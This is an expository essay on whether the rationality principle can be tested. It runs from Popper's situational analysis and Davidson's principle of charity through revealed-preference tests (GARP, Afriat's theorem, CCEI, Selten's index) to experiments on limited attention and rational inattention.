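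Lagueux thinks that even the second version is false, and therefore not empty. He compares the driver with another of Popper's examples, a man who jumps out of the way of a car and collides with a cyclist. The man had not seen the cyclist, so his jump suited the situation as he saw it, whereas the driver can see that his car will not fit and tries anyway. But Lagueux concedes that someone could redescribe the driver as venting his frustration, and that the two cases are hard to distinguish.

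Ostapiuk argues that the second version is unfalsifiable because nobody can know the driver's preferences before he acts. That seems too strong. A passenger could ask the driver beforehand whether he thinks the car will fit and whether he wants to do anything other than park. If he answers no to both and then spends ten minutes trying to squeeze in, his behaviour counts against the principle to the extent that the passenger believes him. Nadeau is right that this version rules out nothing by itself, but it can rule something out when combined with outside evidence of what the agent saw and wanted, as it did for Sen's cake-eating guest.

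Koertge argued that Popper underestimated how much content the rationality principle has and how open it is to criticism. In her version, as Palacio-Vera and Ayala describe it, people may hold unreasonable beliefs and have poor ways of deciding, but they must appraise their situation systematically. This could be false of people who panic, for example. Popper's case for protecting the principle weakens as its content grows, because his main argument was that its failures teach us little. That is false if they reveal when people stop appraising their situation.

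### Protecting utility theory

Ostapiuk brings a similar charge against present-day economics. When experiments show that people give money to strangers, economists can count giving as a source of utility. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, and she maximises her utility whether she gives some away or keeps it all. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction treats even strong addictions as usually rational, and Ostapiuk objects that a heroin addict then maximises her utility whether she takes the drug or abstains. When people make mistakes, economists can add limited time, memory and information to the constraints. In its extreme form, this move leads to the modern claim that every agent is resource-rational by definition.

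He grants that Popper would have allowed some repairs of this kind, and that some parts of the theory, such as the requirement that choices be consistent, are falsifiable. His charge fits some repairs better than others. Becker and Murphy assume that addicts look ahead. A smoker who looks ahead has a reason to cut down as soon as the government announces a tax rise for next year, unlike one who thinks only of today, so the theory could fail if smokers ignored the announcement. But Becker and Murphy also allow people to care very little about the future, and a theorist who had not fixed beforehand how much they care could use this to explain away the failure.

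### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

There may be a deeper reason to keep the principle. Notturno (2013), in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation*, argues that it restricts what can count as a rational explanation. On this view, if we say that someone acted as he did because he is a madman, we admit that we cannot explain what he did. The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further, arguing that we cannot say what people believe or want unless we assume they are roughly rational.

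An action depends on both beliefs and desires, and an observer sees neither directly. When Richard steps into the road, he may want to reach the other side and believe the road is clear, or he may want to be hit and believe a car is coming. Both pairs fit the action. Asking him helps only if the observer understands his words, and the observer already needs some idea of what he believes to work out what they mean. Davidson's solution is to assume that most of Richard's beliefs are true and that his beliefs, desires and actions mostly fit together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

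Davidson did not think experience could overturn this. An observer who found no such pattern would have no grounds for thinking that Richard had beliefs and desires. Davidson compared the case to measuring length. Someone who finds that one stick is longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first will doubt the measurements before concluding that all three results are true.

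The assumption is only that agents are roughly rational, so it allows mistakes and some inconsistent choices. It doesn't predict that Richard will wait at a red light or that his preferences will be free of cycles. It does imply that anything with beliefs and desires will show a good deal of order in its behaviour. But an observer who found a creature without such order would conclude that it had no beliefs, not that the assumption was false, so the assumption restricts how we may describe behaviour without ruling any behaviour out.

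An observer can make predictions once he has used the assumption of rationality to interpret someone. If he has watched Richard wait at a hundred red lights, he can infer that Richard understands the signal and wants to stay alive, and predict that Richard will wait at the next one. If Richard crosses on red, the observer has reason to doubt those inferences, but he can go on assuming that Richard is roughly rational.

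### Explaining past acts and predicting new ones

Situational analysis works best on past actions, where a historian may have letters or witnesses to show what someone knew and wanted. Notturno thinks it is meant only for past actions. *Popperian Situational Analysis* also says we shouldn't expect precise predictions from the method, though the best models might reconstruct past events tolerably well and help people design institutions.

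Popper hoped to explain typical events in society at large, but Nadeau questioned this with an example that Ostapiuk retells. The governor of the Bank of Canada raises the bank's interest rate. A model of his situation can explain that he did so because he is worried about inflation and believes that other banks will follow and consumers will eventually spend less. To predict whether they will, a forecaster needs to know how banks and consumers respond to higher rates, which she cannot infer from the governor's beliefs or the rationality principle.

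She could build models of the banks and the consumers too, but she would need separate evidence for each. Popper's example of seasonal unemployment among builders is easier. Suppose frost stops outdoor work and building firms can dismiss workers at short notice. A firm that wants to avoid paying idle workers will then lay them off in winter. The forecaster can check the frost in weather records and the notice periods in employment contracts, without looking at the layoffs. She can also predict that winter unemployment will rise less in places where dismissing workers is expensive. If it rises just as much there, Popper would tell her to keep the rationality principle and re-examine her assumptions about the firms.

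## How exact axioms make rationality testable

Unlike Popper, the American economist Paul Samuelson wanted economists to test the rationality principle itself. In 1947, as Einsiedler recalls, he asked for operationally meaningful theorems, meaning claims that some conceivable data could refute. He had already proposed in 1938 that consumer theory should start from what people buy at given prices. Later economists worked out exactly which finite lists of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function, so they could check whether people's actual purchases fit.

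### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper has €10 to spend on two goods each day, and write (2, 4) for two units of the first and four of the second. On Monday the goods cost €1 and €2, and she buys (2, 4). On Tuesday they cost €2 and €1, and she buys (4, 2). Each day she spends all €10 and passes up the other day's basket, which would have cost only €8.

If more is always better for her, no utility function fits these purchases. On Monday she could have bought (4, 2) and spent the other €2 on extra units. That larger basket has a higher utility than (4, 2), and she chose (2, 4) over it, so (2, 4) must also have a higher utility than (4, 2). By the same argument, her Tuesday purchase implies that (4, 2) has the higher utility.

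The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. When a shopper buys basket A although she could have afforded basket B, economists say that she has revealed a preference for A over B. If she also reveals a preference for B over C, she has indirectly revealed one for A over C. GARP requires that whenever she has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of such preferences, A costs at least as much as B at the prices at which she bought B. Otherwise she paid more for B than A would have cost, despite having revealed a preference for A. In the example, (2, 4) should have cost at least €10 on Tuesday, but it cost €8.

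The mathematical economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian later restated it in terms of GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes running such tests on language models, gives the modern version. In that version, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all of them fit some utility function under which a small change to the basket could always make the shopper slightly better off.

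One direction takes only a few steps to prove. A shopper who maximises such a function likes what she buys at least as much as anything else she could afford. She likes it strictly more than anything that would have left her with money to spare, since she could have spent that money to get something better than the cheaper option. If a chain leads from A to B, she must therefore like A at least as much as B. But if A was cheaper than B on the day she bought B, she must like B strictly more than A, which is a contradiction. So every maximiser of this kind satisfies GARP.

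The other direction is more surprising, because it starts from bare purchases and produces a utility function. Let xₜ be the basket she bought on day t and pₜ·x the cost of any basket x at that day's prices. If the purchases satisfy GARP, it is possible to find a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The number λₜ is roughly what an extra euro was worth to her on day t. Under the inequality, basket s can be better than basket t by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost that day. For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), the right-hand side is negative whichever basket is s, so each basket would have to be worse than the other and no solution exists.

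Now suppose that she buys (6, 2) on Monday and (2, 6) on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost €14 on the other day, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other, and GARP holds. Setting both utility levels to 10 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then takes, for any basket x, the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all the days. Here that gives

U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y,

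which is just the basket's cost on whichever of the two days it would have been cheaper. Both of her baskets score 10. Nothing that she could afford on Monday can score more, because its score is at most its Monday price, and the same goes for Tuesday. So this function fits both purchases.

A second utility function, which raises each quantity to the power of about 0.37 and adds the results, also fits her choices. The two functions predict different purchases if the goods cost €1 and €3. Under the earlier function, she would spend the whole €10 on the first good. Under the new one, she would buy about 6.6 units of the first good and 1.1 of the second. Passing the test therefore shows that some goal fits her choices, but leaves much open about which goal it is.

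Past purchases can still restrict future ones. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) notes that Varian showed how to derive a range of predictions from GARP alone. Suppose the same shopper has €8 on Wednesday, when both goods cost €1. If she bought (7, 1), she would be choosing it over (6, 2), which she could also afford. But on Monday she bought (6, 2) when (7, 1) would have cost only €9. Together, these choices would violate GARP. Checking the other baskets in the same way shows that she must buy between two and six units of each good to satisfy GARP. This excludes half of her Wednesday budget line, and nobody has to guess her utility function to derive it.

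GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most long records of real choices contain at least one violation. Afriat therefore proposed a score, now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). The analyst counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the failing example, each rejected basket cost €8 when the shopper spent €10. The contradiction remains for any e above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. Economists often interpret this as the shopper wasting up to a fifth of her money.

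The index depends on the worst contradiction in the record, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones. Andrews points out that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. For example, suppose our shopper bought (2, 4) on Monday and three and a third units of each good on Tuesday. Tuesday's basket would have cost exactly €10 on Monday, so shrinking the budget even slightly removes the comparison. Such exact ties are practically impossible when prices are drawn at random. Another measure is how much money a trader could take from her. A trader who bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday would pay €16. If he sold her each day the basket she prefers that day, he would collect €20 and keep €4.

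### The assumptions behind the test

GARP relies on several assumptions, even though it doesn't specify a particular goal. Someone defending a shopper who fails the test could question any of them.

Her tastes may have changed overnight. If she was cooking for herself on Monday and for guests on Tuesday, one utility function can explain the first basket and another the second. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) explain in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that utility may depend on something the observer can't see, such as a reference point against which people judge gains and losses. The choices still satisfy GARP if this factor stays fixed, but they may violate it if the factor changes from one choice to the next.

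She may also not want more. Suppose a recipe takes two units of one good and four of the other, either way round, and she has no use for leftovers or spare change. Then (2, 4) and (4, 2) are equally good and nothing is better, so both purchases make sense. Without the assumption that she wants more, she could be indifferent among all baskets, and the theory would again rule nothing out. By contrast, economists often make stronger assumptions about the shape of the utility function that, with budgets of this kind, no finite list of purchases could refute separately. Afriat's theorem shows that if any function of the required kind fits the purchases, then so does a continuous, increasing one with diminishing returns.

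Finally, the list of goods has to stay the same. If an observer may treat Monday's goods and Tuesday's as different things, they can remove any violation of the axioms by redescribing the goods.

These assumptions serve the same purpose as a stated goal in other predictions, and they are easier to defend in advance than a guess about what someone likes. An experimenter can make them more plausible by collecting all the choices in one sitting, paying in money and offering the same two goods throughout. A violation under those conditions is harder to attribute to guests or recipes than one in a year of supermarket receipts.

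### How much a pass shows

A shopper who passes may have had little chance of failing. Suppose she picks a point on each of the two budget lines, independently and uniformly at random. On Monday she can buy anything from 0 to 10 units of the first good. Her basket (x, y) would also have been affordable on Tuesday only if 2x + y ≤ 10. Since she spends everything, y = (10 − x)/2, so the condition reduces to x ≤ 10/3, which covers a third of the line. By symmetry, a third of Tuesday's line would have been affordable on Monday. She violates GARP only if both picks fall in those thirds, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes with probability 8/9.

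In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of such a test by the chance that a random chooser fails it. Here the power is 1/9, or about 11%. With two budgets for two goods, the power is always below 1/4, wherever the lines are, because the fractions of the two lines that can produce a violation add up to less than one. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income rises, the budget lines never cross, so every purchase passes and the power is zero. A household whose income grows faster than prices change can therefore satisfy GARP for years without any risk of violating it.

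Adding budgets quickly raises the power of the test. Twenty-five budget lines form 300 pairs, and any pair or longer chain may expose a contradiction.

The German economist Reinhard Selten devised an index of predictive success that accounts for how easy a theory is to satisfy. As Einsiedler explains, the index is the share of observed cases that fit the theory (the hit rate) minus the share of possible cases that would fit it (the size of the predicted region). A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. If 95% of real shoppers passed the two-day test, the utility-maximising thesis would score 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80% passed, it would score 0.80 − 0.89 = −0.09, which is worse than a theory that allows everything.

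### Random shoppers also buy less when prices rise

Bronars took his random chooser from Gary Becker, who asked in 1962 what would happen to demand if people didn't maximise anything. Becker imagined consumers who pick any point on their budget line with equal probability. Their average choice is the midpoint, where they spend half their budget on each of two goods. With €10 to spend, they buy an average of five units of a good that costs €1. If its price rises to €2, the average falls to 2.5.

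Random shoppers buy less of a good on average when its price rises, even if they are compensated for the increase. On Monday, they buy an average of 5 units of the first good and 2.5 of the second. Suppose the first good then goes up to €2 while the second stays at €2, and each shopper receives an extra €5, so that this average basket is still just affordable. The new average is 3.75 units of each good. Shoppers buy less of the first good because they can no longer afford some of the baskets that contain a lot of it, while the extra income lets them afford others that contain less.

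Besides sloping the right way, the averages are exactly what a single shopper would buy if she maximised x times y, so they satisfy GARP at every set of prices. A market researcher who saw only total sales would find them perfectly consistent, even though the individual shoppers were choosing at random.

So falling demand at higher prices is no evidence that people maximise utility rather than choose at random within their budgets. Economists have often defended the assumption of rational consumers because it predicts such features of markets well. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, reply that assuming non-rational consumers predicts them equally well. Herbert Simon used Becker's result to support a broader claim. According to Saha (2017), in *Decision Making in Economics*, Simon looked for confirmed facts about whole markets that perfect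 rationality could explain and bounded rationality could not, and he found none. One of his cases was the pay of top executives, which rises with the logarithm of firm size. Profit maximisation yields this pattern only with special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed. The pattern also follows if custom sets each manager's salary at a fixed multiple of the salaries one level down.

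According to Langlois's summary in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because the random consumers still take prices as given. This matters for explaining where prices come from, but it doesn't make falling demand any better as evidence about how consumers choose.

Others have turned Becker's argument into a defence of rational choice theory. They argue that if even random shoppers respond to prices as the theory predicts, economists may treat people as if they maximised, whatever people really do. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* calls this defence "weak" in several senses and argues that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. The survey also examines six experiments that instead use random shopping as a rival hypothesis to test rational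 choice against. Such a test requires a record of what each person buys, because random shoppers' choices are consistent only on average.

Doing better than random choice is also a fairly weak standard. A shopper who always spends half her money on each of two goods, out of habit and without comparing anything, buys Becker's average basket every time. She passes the test on any number of budgets, so the test has no power against her.

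### What people do with 25 budgets

Choi and colleagues ran the test on 1,182 adults from a Dutch panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each person completed 25 rounds online. In each round, the computer drew a random budget line, and the participant divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a position on the line. The computer then selected one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid €0.25 per point. The two "goods" were therefore points if blue was selected and points if red was selected, and the slope of the line set their relative price. Participants could avoid risk by splitting the points equally, or take some risk by putting more into the cheaper account.

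For comparison, the researchers simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random along the same kinds of lines.

| | People | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCEI | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| CCEI above 0.925 | more than 50% | about 5% |
| No violation of GARP | 22.8% | none |

Every simulated participant violated GARP at least once, so the test had a power of 1. Given the auxiliary assumptions, the choices of more than three-quarters of the real participants refuted the strict thesis that each person maximises a utility function without error. But their choices were far more consistent than chance would produce. By another measure, dropping two or three of the average participant's 25 choices makes the rest fully consistent.

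Choi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural threshold for counting choices as close enough to consistent. Varian suggested a CCEI of 0.95 in 1991, and 45.2% of the participants scored higher than that, compared with at most about 5% of the random choosers. Selten's index is therefore at least 0.40 for the thesis that people come within 5% of consistency, while it is about 0.23 for the strict thesis. The looser thesis does better because relaxing the standard adds many more real people than random choosers. This counts in its favour only because Varian had named the threshold before the experiment.

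A high score can also come from a strange way of choosing. Someone who puts every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds has a CCEI of 1, since she acts as if only blue points had any value. But in the many rounds where blue was more expensive, putting everything into red would have given her the same chance of winning a larger prize. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. This treats 30 blue points and 10 red as the same gamble as 10 blue and 30 red, which is reasonable when the accounts are equally likely to pay. Any choice that put fewer points into the cheaper account then counts as a contradiction, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 2.5% of people came close to always choosing one account, so they explain little of the fall.

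Changing how outcomes are described can make the thesis easier or harder to satisfy. The observer of Sen's cake made it easier by splitting one outcome into two. In the mirror test, the researchers made it harder by merging outcomes that differ only in colour. This stricter version tests consistency and also a claim about goals, that people care about amounts and odds and not about colours.

The scores seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Households were 15–19% wealthier when the person in charge of their finances had a CCEI one standard deviation higher, after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. Participants aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920, and those over 65 averaged 0.843. These are correlations, but they would be surprising if the violations were only misclicks.

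The scores don't show why someone was consistent or inconsistent. Choi and colleagues list misjudged payoffs, simplified rules for hard problems and shifting reference points as possible causes of violations. They add that a simple rule can also produce consistency, in which case the ranking an observer infers may not be the person's real one. Satisfying GARP also doesn't support expected utility in particular, because people who are especially averse to disappointment depart from expected utility and can still satisfy GARP perfectly.

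Comparing CCEIs between experiments also takes some care, because adding a budget can lower a person's CCEI but never raise it, which makes longer tests stricter. An earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley used 50 budgets and still found an average of 0.954, so the Dutch sample's lower scores don't come from a stricter test. Aguiar and Kashaev analyse data from an experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the average CCEI was 0.870. They also cite evidence that the CCEI is very sensitive to experimental design.

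A thesis that is strictly false of most people may still help to predict them. Aguiar and Kashaev took a general forecasting program and trained it further on 50-period shopping histories of simulated buyers who satisfied GARP. They then used it to forecast each real participant's remaining choices from the first 35. The extra training cut its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15. This improvement may not all be due to rationality. The simulated buyers were essentially Becker's random shoppers, except that the simulation rejected any purchase inconsistent with the earlier ones under GARP. Training on unfiltered random shoppers would also have taught the program that people buy less of a good when it becomes more expensive, so the fair test of GARP's contribution is how much the filter improves the forecasts.

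### Measuring theories that come as formulas

GARP sorts possible purchases into those it allows and those it forbids, and Selten's index depends on such a sorting. Many theories of choice are instead equations with a few adjustable numbers. Einsiedler explains that the index fails for these theories because their predictions form something like a thin surface in the space of all possible data. The surface has no volume, so the index rates every such theory as maximally restrictive, even one whose surface passes close to almost every possible dataset.

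Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, illustrate the problem with two outcomes, each between 0 and 1. One model predicts that the second outcome is higher than the first. Another divides the square of possible results into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each permits half of the possibilities, so Selten's measure can't distinguish them. But the chessboard model explains little, because every possible result is in or near a black square.

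Their alternative is to ask how closely a model can approximate made-up data. The researcher generates many random data sets that meet some minimal conditions, fits the model to each as well as possible and records the remaining error. Restrictiveness is

average error of the fitted model ÷ average error of a simple baseline,

with both averages taken over the made-up data. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. In the example, the first model scores about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

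A restrictive model can be restrictive in the wrong places, so they pair this score with one for real data. Completeness is

(baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

It is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model delivers.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to 25 gambles with two possible prizes, for which 179 people had stated the sure sums they considered equally good. The baseline was the gamble's average payout. In the made-up data, a gamble had to be worth something between its two prizes, and better prizes or better odds had to make it worth more. Cumulative prospect theory, with three adjustable numbers, had a completeness of 0.95 but a restrictiveness of only 0.28, so it could also have come close to most of the made-up data. Disappointment aversion, with two adjustable numbers, was more restrictive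 at 0.47, but it rules out much of what people actually do, and its completeness was only 0.27.

Prospect theory's fit is still some evidence for it, because the theory matches real people better than arbitrary ones. It removes 95% of the avoidable error on real data and about 72% of the baseline's error on invented data. But that margin is much smaller than one would expect from the 95% alone, and counting the theory's parameters would not have revealed this, because it has only three.

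The scores also depend on which values the theory allows for its adjustable numbers. Fudenberg and colleagues allow any value within wide bounds. Einsiedler uses values from earlier research, and with these prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. A researcher who re-estimates the numbers on each new data set loses that extra restrictiveness.

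## Tests of particular limits: attention, information costs and noisy choice

In the three-option example, the thesis that an agent does as well as its limits allow permitted all 24 choice functions because it didn't specify the limits. Economists have written models that each specify one limit exactly, such as overlooked options, information costs, stopping a search early or making errors, and have worked out which choices would refute each model. Some of these models rule out much more than others, and some can only be tested with richer data than a list of final choices.

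### Overlooked options

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study an agent who has one fixed ranking of the options but may overlook some of them. On each menu she notices at least one option and picks the highest-ranked of those she notices. Without a limit on what she overlooks, the model could explain any choices, so it has one restriction, that removing an option she overlooks does not change what she notices. Formally, if N(S) is the set of options she notices on menu S, and x is on the menu but not in N(S), then N(S without x) = N(S).

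The rule is plausible in several situations. A shopper who has never heard of a certain laptop won't react when the shop stops selling it. A shopper who chooses which laptops to inspect should also obey the rule, because if another laptop were worth inspecting after the withdrawal, she could have inspected it before. Many shortcuts, such as considering only the three cheapest suppliers, obey the rule too. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) regard it as a fundamental property of inattention.

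The rule lets an observer infer preferences from how choices change when an option is removed. Suppose a shopper takes an apple when the shop has apples, bananas and cherries, but takes cherries once the bananas have sold out. If she had overlooked the bananas, she would have noticed the same fruit both times and taken an apple again. So she noticed the bananas and chose the apple over them, which means she prefers apples to bananas. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a complete record of choices fits the model exactly when these inferred preferences never form a cycle.

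A circle in the inferred preferences refutes the model. If there is no circle, at least one ranking agrees with all of those preferences, and the model fits if she notices only her pick and the options ranked below it on each menu. Any option she overlooks then ranks above her pick. Removing that option cannot have changed her pick, because the observer would then have inferred that she prefers the pick to the option, which contradicts the ranking. Since her pick stays the same, she still notices the same options, as the rule requires.

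With three options, all 24 possible choice functions are consistent with the model. Removing an option from a pair leaves only one, so we can infer a preference only when removing an option from the full menu changes the choice. Every inferred preference is therefore for the option she picked from the full menu over one of the others, and such preferences cannot form a cycle. Sen's cake-eating guest, for example, fits the model if he likes the small slice best but overlooks it whenever there are three slices on the plate.

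Four options are enough to refute the model. The shopper who took the apple, and then cherries when the bananas were gone, prefers apples to bananas. Suppose she also takes the banana when the shop has apples, bananas and dates, but takes dates when the apples are gone. By the same reasoning, she prefers bananas to apples, so these four choices refute the model, whatever she would take from the other menus.

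Assuming that the agent always notices at least two options makes the model stricter. She then sees both options in any pair, so her pairwise choices must fit a ranking, and she must pick her first or second choice from the full menu of three. That leaves 12 of the 24 choice functions, the same 12 as when she overlooks one unknown option on the full menu.

The preferences an observer should infer from someone's choices depend heavily on which limit applies. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which displays two of four products. She takes z when all four are in stock, x when y has sold out, and t when z has sold out as well. The first change shows she prefers z to y and the second shows she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. But the shop never puts x in the first aisle while it has y, so she never takes x when y is in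 stock. An observer who assumed she noticed everything would get her preference between x and y backwards. If her choices had contained no such changes, an observer using the model could have inferred nothing about her ranking, since she might have noticed only what she took.

### Records with missing menus

This test compares an agent's choice from a menu with the agent's choice from the same menu minus one option, but an observer has often seen only one of these choices. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more options. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) show in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that incomplete records need a different test.

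Missing menus cause no difficulty when testing ordinary maximisation, because a ranking that fits the observed picks also supplies a pick for every other menu. They do matter for a theory that says only that the agent never picks an option when a better one is available, and allows "better" to run in a circle. Picking a over b, b over c and c over a fits this theory on those three menus, but when all three options are available, each has a better rival and the agent has nothing to pick. De Clippel and Rozen therefore count a record as consistent with a theory only if someone could fill in the missing picks without violating the theory. Earlier studies checked only the menus in the record, and so could accept choices that the theory rules out.

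The same thing can happen with limited attention. Their example has five options and six observed menus, written here with fruit:

| Fruit in the shop | She takes |
|---|---|
| Apple, date, elderberry | Apple |
| Apple, elderberry | Elderberry |
| Banana, elderberry, fig | Elderberry |
| Elderberry, fig | Fig |
| Apple, banana, date | Date |
| Banana, date, elderberry | Banana |

The first two rows show that she prefers apples to dates, and the next two that she prefers elderberries to bananas. These preferences don't form a circle, but the six picks still refute the model because they imply contradictory choices from a shop with only bananas and dates. In the fifth row she took the date although she prefers apples, so she must have overlooked the apple. Without it she would notice the same fruit and still take the date. In the last row she took the banana although she prefers elderberries,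 so she must have overlooked the elderberries, and without them she would still take the banana.

The correct test compares any two menus from which the agent made different picks, provided both menus include both picks. If she had overlooked every option that appears on only one of the menus, she would have noticed the same options both times and made the same pick. She must therefore have noticed at least one of those options, so she prefers her first pick to something found only on the first menu, or her second pick to something found only on the second. De Clippel and Rozen prove that a record of choices fits the model exactly when a single ranking of the options satisfies all of these either-or conditions.

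Finding such a ranking can take a lot of trial and error. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by also offering the overlap of any two menus that produce such a conflict. In the fruit example, that means offering three more pairs: apple and date, banana and elderberry, and banana and date.

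### Knitters choosing patterns

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, tested limited attention and two other models on data that the economist Paola Manzini collected from members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. They used constraint programming, in which software searches for rankings and attention patterns that fit the data, discarding impossible combinations.

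In one experiment, 277 people chose from all 11 menus of two or more that can be made from four knitted dresses. In another, 336 people chose from the 16 menus of two, four or five that can be made from five ponchos, out of 26 possible menus. Everyone received a knitting pattern as a reward. For 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, a single ranking fitted all of the person's choices. Akgün and Gerasimou then compared the remaining 82 and 167 people with 10,000 simulated random choosers for each experiment.

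In the second model, choice overload, an agent who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on any smaller menu that contains it. In the third, shortlisting, she first discards options using one criterion and then chooses among the rest using another.

| Model | Dresses: inconsistent knitters who fit | Dresses: random choosers who fit | Ponchos: inconsistent knitters who fit | Ponchos: random choosers who fit |
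|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice overload | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
| Shortlisting | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |

With the dresses, limited attention fits most of the inconsistent knitters, and the test has a power of about 63%. The test appears to have no power with the ponchos, but that result overstates how much the model allows. The code printed with the study applies the rule about overlooked options only to menus that the knitters faced, and not to the missing three-poncho menus. De Clippel and Rozen warn about this mistake.

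Suppose, for instance, that someone takes poncho a from the full menu of five but never from a menu of four. Removing any other poncho changes her choice, so she must have noticed each of the others and preferred a. She also takes c from {a, c, d, e} but d from {c, d}. Since she prefers a to c, she must have overlooked a on the larger menu. If she had overlooked e as well, she would have noticed the same ponchos on both menus and taken c again, so she noticed e and prefers c to it. If she takes e from {a, b, c, e} but b from {b, e}, the same argument shows that she prefers e to c. Her choices therefore contradict the model, but the code counts them as consistent with it. The true share of random choosers who fit must be below 100%, and the share of knitters may be too.

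The dress data are complete, so they don't have this problem, but a single mistake per person is a simpler explanation for most of the good fit. For 68% of the inconsistent dress choosers, changing one of the 11 choices makes a single ranking fit. Fewer than 2.5% of random choosers come that close. Anyone who follows a ranking but slips on one menu passes the limited-attention test. From the slip, an observer infers that she prefers the option she took by mistake to others on that menu, and may also infer that she prefers the best option on that menu to some that were not on it. These inferences can never form a circle. So at least 68% of this group would have passed even if they had noticed every dress and made one mistake.

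The model also leaves a lot of uncertainty about what these people want. Akgün and Gerasimou found that, for each knitter who fitted it, an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and an attention pattern explained her choices of dresses. Keeping only the combinations in which she notices as much as possible reduced this to about eight. By comparison, an average of 1.5 ordinary rankings came closest to fitting a person's choices.

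### Paying for information

People may also make mistakes because finding out more takes time or effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask which mistakes an agent could make if it weighs the benefits of learning against its cost. They assume an observer knows how likely each state of the world is, what each action is worth in each state, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The observer doesn't need to know what information costs or what the agent learned.

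The first condition, which they call No Improving Action Switches, is that the agent makes good use of whatever she has learned. Let μ(s) be the probability of state s, P(a|s) the frequency of action a in that state, and u(a, s) its value there. For every action a that she takes and every alternative b, the sum over all states of

μ(s) × P(a|s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

must be at least zero. Otherwise she would do better by taking b every time she now takes a.

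Suppose states A and B are equally likely, and she wins €10 for naming the right one. She says "A" 60% of the time in state A and 70% of the time in state B. When she says "A", the state is B 54% of the time (0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54), so she would win more often by saying "B". When she says "B", the state is A 57% of the time. She is right 45% of the time, and could be right 55% of the time by reversing every answer, without learning anything more. High information costs could explain why she is right only 50% of the time, but not 45%. In this example, the condition requires her to say "A" at least as often in state A as in state B.

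The second condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, compares several problems. Suppose that in another round of the same task the prize is only €5. She is right 80% of the time for €5 and 70% of the time for €10, so her expected winnings are €4 and €7, or €11 in total. If she had instead been right 70% of the time for €5 and 80% of the time for €10, her expected winnings would have been €3.50 and €8, or €11.50 in total. This swap uses the same two ways of paying attention, so the total cost would not change, whatever each of them costs.

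The argument works for any prizes. If the prizes are r₁ and r₂, her accuracies q₁ and q₂, and the unknown costs k₁ and k₂, doing her best in each round means that

r₁q₁ − k₁ ≥ r₁q₂ − k₂ and r₂q₂ − k₂ ≥ r₂q₁ − k₁.

Adding these inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (r₂ − r₁)(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0. She must therefore be at least as accurate when the prize is larger. With more than two problems, the condition is that no reshuffling of attention among them could raise the total value. Caplin and Dean prove that if both conditions hold, some cost of information explains the choices. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the second condition is a special case of GARP, so the test is closely related to the one for shoppers.

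The test assumes that a given way of paying attention takes the same effort in every round. If the €10 round came last, a defender of the theory could say the participant was tired by then. An experimenter can rule this out by mixing up the order of the rounds. Another weakness is that a participant can pass by guessing at random and being right half the time at both prizes, since gathering information may have taken more effort than either prize was worth to her.

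Stronger assumptions about costs produce more precise predictions. Many applications assume that the cost of learning is proportional to the reduction in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In the two-state task, the logarithm of q/(1 − q), where q is her accuracy, must then be proportional to the prize. Suppose she is right 60% of the time for €5, or odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the prize squares the odds to 9 to 4, so she should be right 69% of the time for €10. Without this assumption, Caplin and Dean's conditions allow any accuracy of 60% or more.

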